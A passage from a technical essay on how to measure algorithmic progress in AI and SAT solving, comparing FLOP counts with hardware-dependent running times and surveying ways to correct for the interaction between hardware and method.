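The estimate of progress can also be too high if data looks less valuable than it is. This can happen when a laboratory with a better method wins with a modest budget and sees no reason to spend more.

Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues had collected, with true progress set at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% a year when better methods tended to be used with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to be used with smaller ones (−0.5). These numbers depend on how much methods differ within a year, which Whitfill had to assume.

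To guess which case applies, Whitfill compared values of β, the exponent for data. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by β, so the fit may overstate the rate about ninefold. In a post about the note *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill calls this weak evidence.

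A ninefold error in the rate matters far more than a ninefold error in the total, because the rate compounds. With β at 0.04, a token becomes about 2.5 times as useful each year. Raising β to 0.37, with nothing else changed, would reduce the yearly improvement to about 10% and lengthen the halving time for compute from eight or nine months to over four years.

A correction that large is hard to believe. When Ho and colleagues compared language models with similar scores directly, without the statistical model, they got halving times of 6 to 15 months, depending on the score. Another explanation they give for the low exponent is that most of their models fall within a range of budgets where the two values are hard to distinguish by fitting. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, which doesn't rely on this fit, implies a halving time of about 11 months, though much of the reconstruction is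 extrapolation.

Hardware can bias estimates of progress in either direction. Transformers need fewer FLOPs than LSTMs for the same loss and run well on accelerators, so laboratories gave them large compute budgets, which makes the estimates too low. A method that saves FLOPs but runs slowly tends to get a smaller compute budget, which makes the estimates too high.

### From FLOPs to hours

The earlier conversion for the LSTM and the transformer multiplies the gain in FLOPs by the ratio of the new method's utilisation to the old one's. The same calculation works for any two methods that use numbers of the same precision.

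Suppose an old method needs 10¹⁸ FLOPs and a new one needs 10¹⁷. The utilisations in this example are invented:

| | Old machine, peak 1 trillion FLOPs per second | New machine, peak 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 926 hours at 30% | 56 hours at 5% |
| New method | 111 hours at 25% | 0.7 hours at 40% |
| Gain in FLOPs | 10× | 10× |
| Gain in hours | 8.3× | 80× |

A timed re-run on the new machine would show an 80-fold gain, nearly ten times what users of the old machine would have seen. Counting FLOPs gives a 10-fold gain, much closer to the historical figure. But users of the new machine do finish 80 times sooner, and the FLOP count misses most of that speedup. The FLOP count matches the speedup only on a machine where both methods have the same utilisation, and such a machine may never have existed.

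Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves give a gain of about 26-fold from LSTMs to transformers when the LSTM trains with 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The crossed experiment by Pöppel and colleagues and the V100 estimate suggest how large this gain is when measured in hours. The table's figures for the A100s and H100s are based on the assumption that the LSTM and the transformer did about the same arithmetic per token.

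| Machine | Transformer's advantage in utilisation | Gain in hours |
|---|---|---|
| A processor that does one operation at a time | 1× | 26× |
| A100s, built-in LSTM | 1.05× | 27× |
| H100s, built-in LSTM | 1.55× | 40× |
| V100, estimate for a batch of 256 | 1.3× | 34× |
| V100, estimate for a batch of 8 | 27× | about 700× |

Modern hardware inflates the FLOP gain by at most about half when the code is good and the batches are large, but its effect can be much larger than the FLOP gain when batches are small. Someone who timed an LSTM with its original small batches could accurately measure a several-hundredfold gain, but most of it would come from how inefficiently the LSTM ran on modern hardware.

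The correction can also reduce the estimated gain. MobileNet, ShuffleNet and EfficientNet all rely on depthwise convolutions, which in the earlier one-layer example on a V100 cut FLOPs by a factor of 8.4 but time by a factor of at most 2.1. If EfficientNet as a whole ran at a quarter of AlexNet's utilisation, its 44-fold gain would shrink to 11-fold, because it would need 22 times fewer passes but each would take twice as long.

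For the same layer, the depthwise pair would have had a larger speed advantage on 2012 hardware. AlexNet trained on GTX 580 graphics cards, which could perform about 1.58 trillion 32-bit FLOPs per second and move 192 gigabytes per second. At those rates, the standard convolution takes at least 18.7 milliseconds and the depthwise pair at least 2.6, so the pair could be up to 7 times as fast. That is much closer to the 8.4-fold reduction in FLOPs than the V100's 2.1 is. A timed re-run on a V100 would therefore understate what this idea could have saved in 2012, if somebody had written efficient code for it.

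### How much FLOP counts leave out

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the 2024 starting program took 45 minutes. The record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year, about 19 times faster than the starting program. Entrants adopted a new optimiser, 8-bit arithmetic in the last layer, and shorter attention windows, among many other changes.

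The contest keeps the machine and the performance threshold fixed, so it is good for comparing FLOPs with hours. From 2024 to 2026, the estimated FLOPs fell almost as much as the time did. Everything else, including better utilisation and lower precision, contributed a factor of only about 1.1. AI models roughly estimated the FLOP counts from the contest's records, so a factor this close to 1 could be too high or too low.

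There are two reasons to expect a small factor here. The starting program already used Flash Attention and merged many small GPU operations into larger ones, which left little room for better utilisation. The contest also accepts an entry only if it saves time on H100s. A change that cut FLOPs but ran badly on those chips would not have set a record, so the records overstate how closely FLOPs and time are correlated in general.

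Going back to 2019 brings in an earlier and less efficient program. Training the largest version of GPT-2 cost OpenAI roughly $43,000 to $50,000 that year. In 2024, Karpathy trained a model that matched it on one benchmark for $672. Starting from the upper figure, the cost fell 74-fold, which splits into

74 ≈ 11 (cheaper arithmetic) × 3 (fewer FLOPs) × 2.25 (everything else).

The last factor is whatever the others leave unexplained, so it includes all their errors. One of these errors looks substantial. The factor of 11 uses a peak rate of 1,979 trillion FLOPs per second for the H100, which is its rate for 8-bit numbers. Karpathy's program used 16-bit numbers, for which the peak is 989 trillion. Using the 16-bit rate, arithmetic became only 5.5 times cheaper, and the last factor rises to about 4.5.

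The saving in FLOPs is also uncertain, because the factor of 3 assumes that GPT-2 went through its training text about ten times, and OpenAI never reported the actual number. The prices and the number of passes could easily be off by a factor of four, so the remainder could be anything from no gain to more than a tenfold gain.

The ImageNet contest that Hernandez and Brown cite is an older case, from image recognition, with a larger gap. Costs in the contest fell 184-fold. Even if that included the whole tenfold saving in FLOPs, a factor of about 18 would remain, and nobody has separated how much of it came from chips, prices, precision and utilisation.

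### Ceilings and double counting

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that, for a given chip and training method, the gains from fitting a program to its hardware eventually run out, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't take up less than one bit. He thinks such work might make a carelessly written early program 20 times as fast, or about 3 times as fast if the easiest improvements have already been made.

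When chips and clusters keep changing, engineers can go on making these gains for years, and it becomes easy to count them twice. One of Byrnes's examples is a company that trains at 60% utilisation and buys more chips. Communication between the chips gets harder and utilisation falls to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. With invented peak rates, the steps look like this:

| | Peak rate | Utilisation | FLOPs performed per second |
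|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| More chips | 150 | 40% | 60 |
| Better code | 150 | 60% | 90 |

The company now does 1.5 times as much arithmetic per second. Someone who credits the chips with a factor of 1.5, because the peak rate rose by half, and the code with another 1.5 will claim a factor of 2.25. Both factors are real under some definition, but they describe the same increase, so multiplying them counts the interaction twice. In terms of the four runs, the 1.5 for the chips is the gain with the new code, and the 1.5 for the code is the gain on the new cluster.

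A similar problem arises when a new chip supports a shorter number format and engineers adapt a training method to use it. The saving looks to them like a software improvement, but the chip's higher peak rate also reflects it.

Byrnes applies this to a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithmic improvements are now worth about a factor of 4 a year. Over seven years, that would compound to a factor of about 16,000, and Byrnes reads Amodei's description as implying at least 3,000. Amodei explicitly includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. These gains have a ceiling, so Byrnes suspects they could account for so large a total only if some were counted twice. Byrnes notes that Amodei knows far more than he does about training such models. Some readers objected that Amodei meant the current rate, not a seven-year average.

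Estimates that count FLOPs throughout mostly avoid this double counting. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the FLOPs used by the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a combined 7.5-million-fold increase. Better utilisation raises only the first factor, so their estimate counts it once, though as growth in compute even when it comes from better code.

An earlier version of Byrnes's post put the gain from such optimisations at up to 20-fold for language models. In reply, one reader listed the utilisation that large training runs had actually reached:

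| Training run | Hardware | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (2019) | One V100 | 30% |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,000 TPUs | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| MegaScale (2024) | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 (2025) | 32,000 H100s | 39% |

The reader concluded that utilisation had risen less than twofold in six years, because most of the engineering work only kept it from falling as clusters grew. This small rise is good evidence that better utilisation can't explain thousandfold gains, but it doesn't show that the engineers achieved little. The 2019 program reached 30% on a single processor and might have done far worse on 32,000. Nobody has run it on that many, so another of the four cells is empty.

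The runs on the list may also have had unusually high utilisation. GPT-2's 32 TPU devices each had a peak of about 420 trillion FLOPs per second, so together they could have performed 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs in a week. If the model was trained on 100 billion tokens, it needed about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 11% of that peak. The same calculation for Karpathy's version gives 39%. Reflection AI's run in 2026 averaged only 18%.

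Byrnes also checked his view against a more recent replication of GPT-2, which cost $73, about 600 times less than the original. He suggested factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimisations and 8 for better data. These are guesses that he chose to fit the total, so they show little more than that his account is possible. He added that GPUs have probably become better suited to transformers since 2019 in ways that peak rates don't fully reflect. That would also be an interaction, but he doesn't give it a separate factor.

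### Why the transformer era is a poor guide to earlier networks

All of these decompositions compare transformers with other transformers. Transformers already ran at roughly 10 to 50% utilisation in 2019, and their designers had chosen an architecture that suits GPUs. Non-FLOP gains of 1.1, 2.25 or 4.5 among transformers are weak evidence of how much was gained by switching to them from earlier architectures.

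LSTMs had more room to improve than transformers. Appleyard and colleagues found that plain LSTM code used about 7% of a GPU's peak rate, and they made it 11 times as fast. That speedup is larger than any of those estimates for transformers, and an estimate that counts FLOPs leaves it out.

A field that moved from plain recurrent networks at 7% utilization to transformers at 40% would have cut the hours needed by a factor of almost 6, on top of any savings in FLOPs. Over nine years, this adds about 21% a year. This gain can happen only once, which fits Byrnes's view that such gains have a ceiling, but a method that starts at 7% has much more room to improve before reaching it.

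It is unclear how much of the sixfold gain is due to the transformer. The better LSTM code would have achieved most of it, at least for networks of that size. The gain is also for GPUs, so it can't be used to estimate how much faster a transformer would have run on an ordinary processor in 2012.

### What a forecaster can infer

If the supply of new chips stopped, the most useful past estimates would be those of FLOP savings at a fixed budget, provided the new methods run about as well as the old ones on today's chips. The speedrun is the most direct evidence that such savings can continue, since entrants improved the time 19-fold on the same eight H100s. But its models are small, some of the tricks probably won't work on larger ones, and many of the ideas came from researchers whose hardware was improving.

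Rates that look similar at first can lead to very different forecasts. Byrnes puts improvements in core learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, at probably less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. For models the size of the small GPT-2, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026. Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months corresponds to a factor of 2.8. Over five years with no new chips, the three rates would give:

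| Yearly factor | Gain after five years |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.7× |
| 1.6 | 10× |
| 2.8 | about 180× |

The highest rate is the least suitable for this purpose because it comes from a period when budgets grew enormously, and part of it probably reflects gains that increase with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, total algorithmic progress may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law over ten years.

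Better utilisation would also help, but a laboratory that trains at 40% utilisation could gain at most another factor of 2.5, and in practice less. Switching to a shorter number format could help too, if the existing chips support it and the method works with it. Figures in dollars, such as the 184-fold and 600-fold falls in cost, depend on chips continuing to get cheaper, so they would not carry over.

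If chips do keep improving, a forecaster can use the larger totals but has to count utilisation only once. A forecast of the FLOPs that laboratories will perform already includes future utilisation, so it should be multiplied only by FLOP savings. A forecast of peak capacity needs a separate factor for utilisation. Based on the runs since 2019, the safest assumption is that utilisation will stay roughly level, though engineers have had to keep rewriting code for larger clusters to hold it there.

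Researchers disagree about whether a fixed stock of chips would also slow the discovery of new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in training the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind each. It concludes that compute limits alone, even ones as strict as eight H100s, probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues expect a larger effect, because the most valuable methods may look unremarkable until somebody tries them at scale.

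The two conclusions can be reconciled, because a cap could leave most innovations possible and still block the few that matter most. Counting innovations wouldn't reveal this. Barnett also found that the resources used for the more demanding innovations doubled each year, so a cap that seems mild for past work might restrict more future work.

A cap of eight H100s also limits the number of chips but not their design. Researchers under the cap would still have processors designed for large matrix multiplications, and would tend to discover methods that suit those processors. Methods that need fewer FLOPs but a different kind of processor would save little time until somebody built that processor.

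## Ways to measure progress with less bias

Each correction below supplies the result of a missing run, usually of the new method on the old machine, by either measuring or calculating it. The corrections that take less work rest on stronger assumptions about how programs behave on different machines.

### Running both methods on both machines

A crossed experiment, which runs both programs on both machines, needs one set of problems and a threshold that all four runs can reach. It measures the gain on each machine and how that gain differs between them, without assuming how either program scales.

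The experiment fails if one of the four runs can't be done because the old machine has too little memory or can't run current software. If only the run of the new method on the old machine is missing, the other three are still enough to calculate the new method's gain on the new machine and the old method's speedup from hardware, but not the interaction between method and hardware. Even when all four runs are complete, the setup may not be quite historical. In the SAT time leap, for instance, the 1999 computer ran a 2019 operating system.

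Timings on a single processor also vary more than most people expect. Fichte, Hecher and colleagues (2021), in *Complications for Computational Experiments from Modern Processors*, ran the SAT solver CaDiCal on 200 problems, using a laptop processor with six cores. They changed only the number of problems it worked on at once, with a separate copy of the solver for each:

| Copies running at once | Typical clock speed | Solved within 1 minute | Solved within 15 minutes |
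|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 GHz | 132 | 191 |
| 4 | 3.30 GHz | 120 | 190 |
| 8 | 2.81 GHz | 98 | 183 |
| 12 | 2.59 GHz | 80 | 176 |

The processor did not sustain its advertised maximum of 4.7 GHz even with one copy running. Running more copies made it hotter, so it slowed down, and beyond six, the copies had to share cores. Running many copies is still very tempting, because twelve at a time finished the whole experiment in 1.6 hours instead of 7.4.

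Counting solved problems can also hide differences in speed. On three server processors, CaDiCal solved 189 or 190 problems, but the total time it spent on them ranged from 3.8 to 5.1 hours.

Such noise limits how small an interaction an experiment can detect. Suppose each of the four times has an independent random error of about 10%. The interaction combines all four, so its error is about √4 × 10% = 20%. A value of 1.2 from single runs is therefore compatible with no interaction, and only a value of about 1.5 or more would stand out from the noise. Sixteen repetitions of each run would cut the interaction's error to about 5%.

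Repetition does not help if the test conditions favour one method. A solver that depends on the cache, for example, may slow down more than its rival when other copies are running. Fichte and colleagues suggest fixing the clock at a speed the processor can hold and keeping other users off the machine. On their laptop, 3 GHz was stable with one or two copies running. They trust a tenfold difference between solvers, but question whether modern hardware allows accurate comparisons at the 10% level.

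### Restricting a modern machine

Researchers without an old computer can approximate its specifications on a modern one by capping the memory, pinning the program to one core, lowering the clock speed, and compiling without vector instructions. They can then run the old and new algorithms under these limits to estimate the new algorithm's gain on the old machine.

Limiting a modern processor's clock speed leaves much of its design in place. When Fichte and colleagues held the laptop processor at 0.5 GHz, CaDiCal solved 160 problems, compared with 98 on the Pentium III, which runs at about the same clock speed. At full speed the laptop solved 191, so an eightfold cut in clock speed removed only a third of the difference between the two machines. A slower clock does narrow the speed gap between processor and memory, since main memory doesn't slow down with the processor. But the laptop still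 has far larger caches, predicts branches better, and completes more instructions per cycle.

Those remaining features may help one method more than the other, so a restricted run can still be biased in either direction.

Someone who wants to restrict a benchmark to the arithmetic of 2012 has to check the precision a library uses internally, as well as the precision the program requests. *AD for an Array Language with Nested Parallelism* (2022) compares LSTM programs on two GPUs, with all data in 32-bit numbers. PyTorch's built-in LSTM was so much faster than the others that the researchers suspected it was switching to 16-bit matrix circuits internally. Its lead on each GPU roughly followed the ratio of that GPU's 16-bit to 32-bit peak rates.

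### Simulating the old processor

A detailed simulator models another processor's work cycle by cycle, using a description of that processor, including its cache sizes, its delays, and how many instructions it can handle at once. The researcher runs both methods in the simulator to get estimated times and counts of events such as cache misses. An ordinary emulator is not enough because it reproduces the old machine's instructions but not their timing.

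Simulation can separate causes that a real machine mixes together. One can enlarge the cache, say, and leave everything else alone.

The main obstacle to simulation is speed. Suppose a simulator executes a million instructions per second, and the 467 MHz Pentium III from the time leap averaged one instruction per cycle. A full 900-second run would be about 420 billion instructions and take nearly five days to simulate. Running six solvers on 200 problems could take up to 16 years on one core. Researchers therefore simulate short samples, or only one part of the machine, as LaMarca and Ladner did with the cache. The accuracy of the result also depends on how accurately the processor is described, and manufacturers rarely publish every detail.

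For some programs, limiting the amount of computation is a much easier substitute for running them on old hardware. Hippke limited the number of positions a chess engine could search, which reproduces how much an old processor could search but none of the processor's other properties.

### Rescaling with a reference program

Rescaling multiplies a published time by the ratio of a reference program's times on the new and old machines. Clique researchers use dfmax as the reference program. For comparisons with earlier work, *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms* ranks running the original code first, writing a new implementation of comparable quality second, and scaling published times last.

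Clock speed alone is a bad substitute for a reference program. Slides published by NISS, a US statistics institute, list running times for the same travelling-salesman program on a 10,000-city problem. The program took 9.8 seconds on a 150 MHz computer from 1993, 1.8 seconds on a 400 MHz computer from 2000, and 0.57 seconds on a 2.6 GHz computer from 2008. Between the 1993 and 2000 computers, clock speed rose by a factor of 2.7 and the program's speed by a factor of 5.4. Between the 2000 and 2008 computers, clock speed rose by a factor of 6.5 but the program's speed by a factor of only 3.2.

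More hardware details improve the prediction, but it can still be far off. Newsham, Ganesh and Fischmeister (2019), in *Predicting SAT Solver Performance on Heterogeneous Hardware*, ran five SAT solvers on 26 machines. They predicted each solver's time on an unseen machine from its clock speed, memory and number of cores. The median error was between 46 and 104 seconds, depending on the solver. The worst error exceeded 100,000 seconds for every solver, although no run could last longer than 7,200 seconds. Time also followed clock speed more closely on some problems than on others, so one conversion factor would be wrong even for a single program.

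Johnson and McGeoch (2007), in *Experimental Analysis of Heuristics for the STSP*, used a conversion factor that depends on problem size. They had helped organise a contest for programs that find short round trips through a set of cities. Fifteen research groups ran their own programs on their own computers, and each also ran a simple reference program, Greedy, on problems from 1,000 to 10 million cities.

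Johnson and McGeoch converted each time using the ratio of Greedy's time on their standard machine, a 500 MHz Alpha, to its time on the group's machine for the same number of cities. They interpolated for sizes in between. Size matters because a small problem may fit in one machine's cache but not in another's. The *Results Page* (2002) of DIMACS, the centre that hosted the contest, notes that the fastest machines on small problems are not always the fastest on large ones.

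Johnson and McGeoch tested the conversion by running two programs on both the Alpha and a 196 MHz MIPS machine. The estimates were typically within a factor of two of the true times. As problems grew, estimates for Greedy went from too low to too high, while those for Lin-Kernighan, a stronger program, did the reverse. They suggest that Lin-Kernighan needs more memory and that the MIPS machine's larger cache suited it. The error depends on the combination of program and machine, and its direction changes with problem size. They concluded that programs from different groups can be compared with confidence only when the differences reach an order of magnitude or the growth rates clearly differ.

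A later contest used rescaling only for the preliminaries. In the 2021–22 competition described in DIMACS's *Capacitated VRP*, entrants first planned delivery routes on their own computers. DIMACS's *CVRP Competition Updates* (2021) assigned each registered computer a fixed benchmark score for this phase. The organisers then ran the finalists' programs on common machines.

### Limiting the chance of favouring the new algorithm

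Researchers sometimes have an old algorithm's published results and running times, but neither its code nor its machine. If they overestimate the factor that converts those times to their own machine, the new algorithm gets too much time and may win unfairly. *On the Fair Comparison of Optimization Algorithms in Different Machines* (Arza, Ceberio and colleagues, 2023) presents a procedure that limits this risk.

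They want the equivalent run time, which is how long the new machine would need to repeat exactly what the old algorithm did on the old one. To predict it, they timed a reference workload on eight computers. The workload consisted of four optimisation algorithms on 16 problems each. Its running time fell roughly in a straight line as the processor's PassMark score rose. PassMark is a public benchmark, and the procedure uses its score for a single core. The prediction is

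t₂ = t₁ × (3223.49 − s₂) / (3223.49 − s₁) × γ

where t₁ is the published time, and s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the old algorithm's machine and the researcher's own. The last factor, γ, is a safety margin between 0 and 1. A smaller γ gives the new algorithm less time. To find out how small it should be, Arza and colleagues repeatedly left two processors and one task out of the fit, predicted the missing time, and counted how often the prediction was too long.

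In one example, the published algorithm ran for 50.1 seconds on a processor with a score of 2,182. The researcher's processor scored 1,012, so the predicted time without a margin is about 106 seconds. To keep the chance that the predicted time is too long to 1%, it must be multiplied by γ ≈ 0.585, which reduces it to 62 seconds.

The new algorithm then runs for the predicted time on each problem, and a sign test compares its wins and losses. In the example, the new algorithm won 13 of 22 problems, lost four and tied five. If the algorithms were equally good, the chance of four or fewer losses in the 17 untied problems would be about 2.5%. The corrected test allows for a 1% chance per problem that extra time turned a loss into a win. This raises the figure to 3.3%, still below the usual 5% significance threshold.

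The test can only support the new algorithm. If the new algorithm loses, it may have had too little time, so the result isn't evidence that the old one is better.

Like rescaling with dfmax, the procedure assumes an interaction of 1, apart from errors that γ can offset. It also treats those errors as nearly independent from problem to problem, which Arza and colleagues admit is doubtful because all the runs involve the same two machines. If the new machine speeds up the old algorithm unusually much, every predicted runtime is too long. With an error as large as the fivefold one in Prosser's clique comparison, the new algorithm would get nearly three times too much time on every problem, even with γ at 0.585.

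The formula applies to single-core programs whose speed depends on the processor rather than memory, run on processors that score between 411 and 2,185. It gives negative times for scores above 3,223, which recent desktop processors exceed. It would have to be refitted for GPUs, which Arza and colleagues expect to be harder.

### Counting operations together with memory traffic

Researchers can count operations without running the old hardware, and the counts make experiments repeatable. *A Theoretician's Guide* objects to comparisons that run every algorithm for an hour, since a machine ten times as fast could change the ranking. It recommends stopping each algorithm after a fixed number of steps and reporting the running time separately. However, operation counts may not track running time when the algorithms use different methods. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning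 Inference* (2021) cites a similar result for energy use, which tracks FLOPs closely within one neural-network architecture but less closely across several.

Adding memory traffic, as in the V100 estimates, removes part of this weakness. The inputs are each method's FLOPs, the bytes it moves, and each machine's peak rate and memory bandwidth. If arithmetic and data movement overlap perfectly, then

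time ≥ the larger of (FLOPs / peak rate) and (bytes / bandwidth).

Doing this for all four runs gives an estimate of the interaction without owning either machine.

The GTX 580, the card used to train AlexNet, can do about 8 FLOPs in the time it takes to move one byte. An H100 can do about 330 in 16-bit arithmetic, using the bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second that Pöppel and colleagues give. An LSTM's recurrent multiplication does two FLOPs per weight for each sequence in the batch, so arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch size of about 16 with 4-byte numbers on the GTX 580 and about 330 with 2-byte numbers on the H100.

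At a batch size of 64, the LSTM could therefore reach the old card's full arithmetic rate but at most 19% of the new card's. A rival limited by arithmetic on both cards would have a speedup about 5 times as large as the LSTM's, which is an interaction of about 5.

However, the number of bytes depends on the code. The H100's on-chip memory delivers around 33 terabytes per second, so a program that keeps the weights there needs a batch of only about 30, and the predicted interaction disappears. The calculation also omits start-up delays and waiting between steps, so real times can be much longer than the bound.

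### Rewriting the old method with equal effort

The remaining correction is to tune both programs for the new machine. This requires a clear description of both methods and a set amount of programming time for each. The programmer finds the slow parts of each program on the new machine and, as under Amos's rule, tries each improvement on both programs where it applies. This gives a fairer estimate of the gain on the new machine, but not of the gain on the old one.

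Disabling the optimizations in both programs is not an adequate shortcut. *A Theoretician's Guide* points out that the same optimization may help one method much more than another, and that the difference can't be known without testing. It also advises against working to gain the last 10% of speed.

Equal hours of optimisation may not bring equal benefits, and the benefit depends on the machine. *LightSeq2* (2021) describes faster GPU code for transformers that sped up training by 1.4 to 2.8 times on V100s and 1.5 to 3.5 times on the newer A100s. Optimising only the transformer would thus tend to increase its apparent gain more on the newer chip.

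### A worked example: an LSTM and a transformer

The example below compares an LSTM with a transformer on a GTX 580 and an H100. The peak rates are real and the other numbers are invented for illustration, though the final saving in FLOPs is close to the 22-fold saving from Gundlach and colleagues' curves at this budget.

The researcher starts with a naive re-run on the H100. The LSTM uses a plain loop, 32-bit numbers and its original settings, including a batch size of 8. The transformer uses modern code and 16-bit numbers. Both train until they reach the same loss.

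| Version of the re-run | LSTM: FLOPs and speed | LSTM time | Transformer time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 8 × 10¹⁷ at 2 trillion per second | 400,000 s | 125 s | 3,200× |
| Better LSTM code | 8 × 10¹⁷ at 10 trillion | 80,000 s | 125 s | 640× |
| 16-bit numbers and a batch of 64 | 10 × 10¹⁷ at 100 trillion | 10,000 s | 125 s | 80× |
| Equal tuning of both | 5 × 10¹⁷ at 100 trillion | 5,000 s | 100 s | 50× |

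The larger batch lets the LSTM run ten times as many FLOPs per second, but it needs 25% more FLOPs to reach the threshold. Tuning halves the FLOPs the LSTM needs and reduces the transformer's from 2.5 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁶. The transformer runs at 200 trillion FLOPs per second throughout.

Someone choosing between the two today should use the factor of 50, which is the product of a 25-fold reduction in FLOPs and a twofold speed advantage on the H100.

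To estimate the gain in 2012, the researcher replaces that twofold advantage with an estimate for the GTX 580. The LSTM should do relatively better on this older card, which has no matrix circuits and needs only small batches to be fully used, but neither program has been run on it. If the transformer's utilisation is between 0.7 and 1.5 times the LSTM's, the gain is between 25 × 0.7 ≈ 18 and 25 × 1.5 ≈ 38.

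It is also unclear whether a team in 2012 could have done the tuning. At 30% utilisation, one LSTM run of 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs takes 12 days on the GTX 580, so 20 trials would take eight months on one card. With the original settings and batch size, the saving in FLOPs is (8 × 10¹⁷) / (2.5 × 10¹⁶) = 32, and the upper end of the range becomes 32 × 1.5 = 48.

The estimated gain on the old card is therefore 18 to 48, compared with 3,200 from the naive re-run. Most of the correction came from better code, matching precision, a larger batch and fair tuning, none of which required an old GPU. With both methods tuned, the interaction is between 50 / 38 ≈ 1.3 and 50 / 18 ≈ 2.8. For a network built from depthwise convolutions, the last step, moving from the new card to the old one, would instead raise the estimated gain.

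The easiest way to narrow the range is to time a few hundred training steps of each network on a GTX 580. The number of steps needed to reach the threshold hardly depends on the machine if the batch size and precision stay the same, so the networks don't have to be trained that far. Current machine-learning frameworks don't support the card, so someone would have to write the code for it.

### What to report

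Fichte and colleagues propose that papers with experiments include a short protocol as an appendix. For estimates of algorithmic progress, it should state at least these items for every run:

- The machine, including its memory, its clock speed during the run and how many jobs it was running.
- The implementation, with the versions of the program, compiler and libraries. *LSTM Benchmarks for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2018) found that this choice alone could change an LSTM's training speed by up to 7.2 times.
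- The precision that the processor used, which may differ from the precision of the stored numbers.
- The batch size, and whether it is the original one.
- The tuning budget for each method, in trials and in compute.
- The threshold, and ideally the cost of reaching an easier and a harder one as well.
- The utilisation of each method, with the peak rate used to calculate it.

*A Theoretician's Guide* also recommends reporting the date, in case someone later upgrades the machine, and publishing the running times of a freely available reference program on problems of several sizes. Later researchers can then run the same program to calibrate their own computers against the original machine, which may no longer exist.
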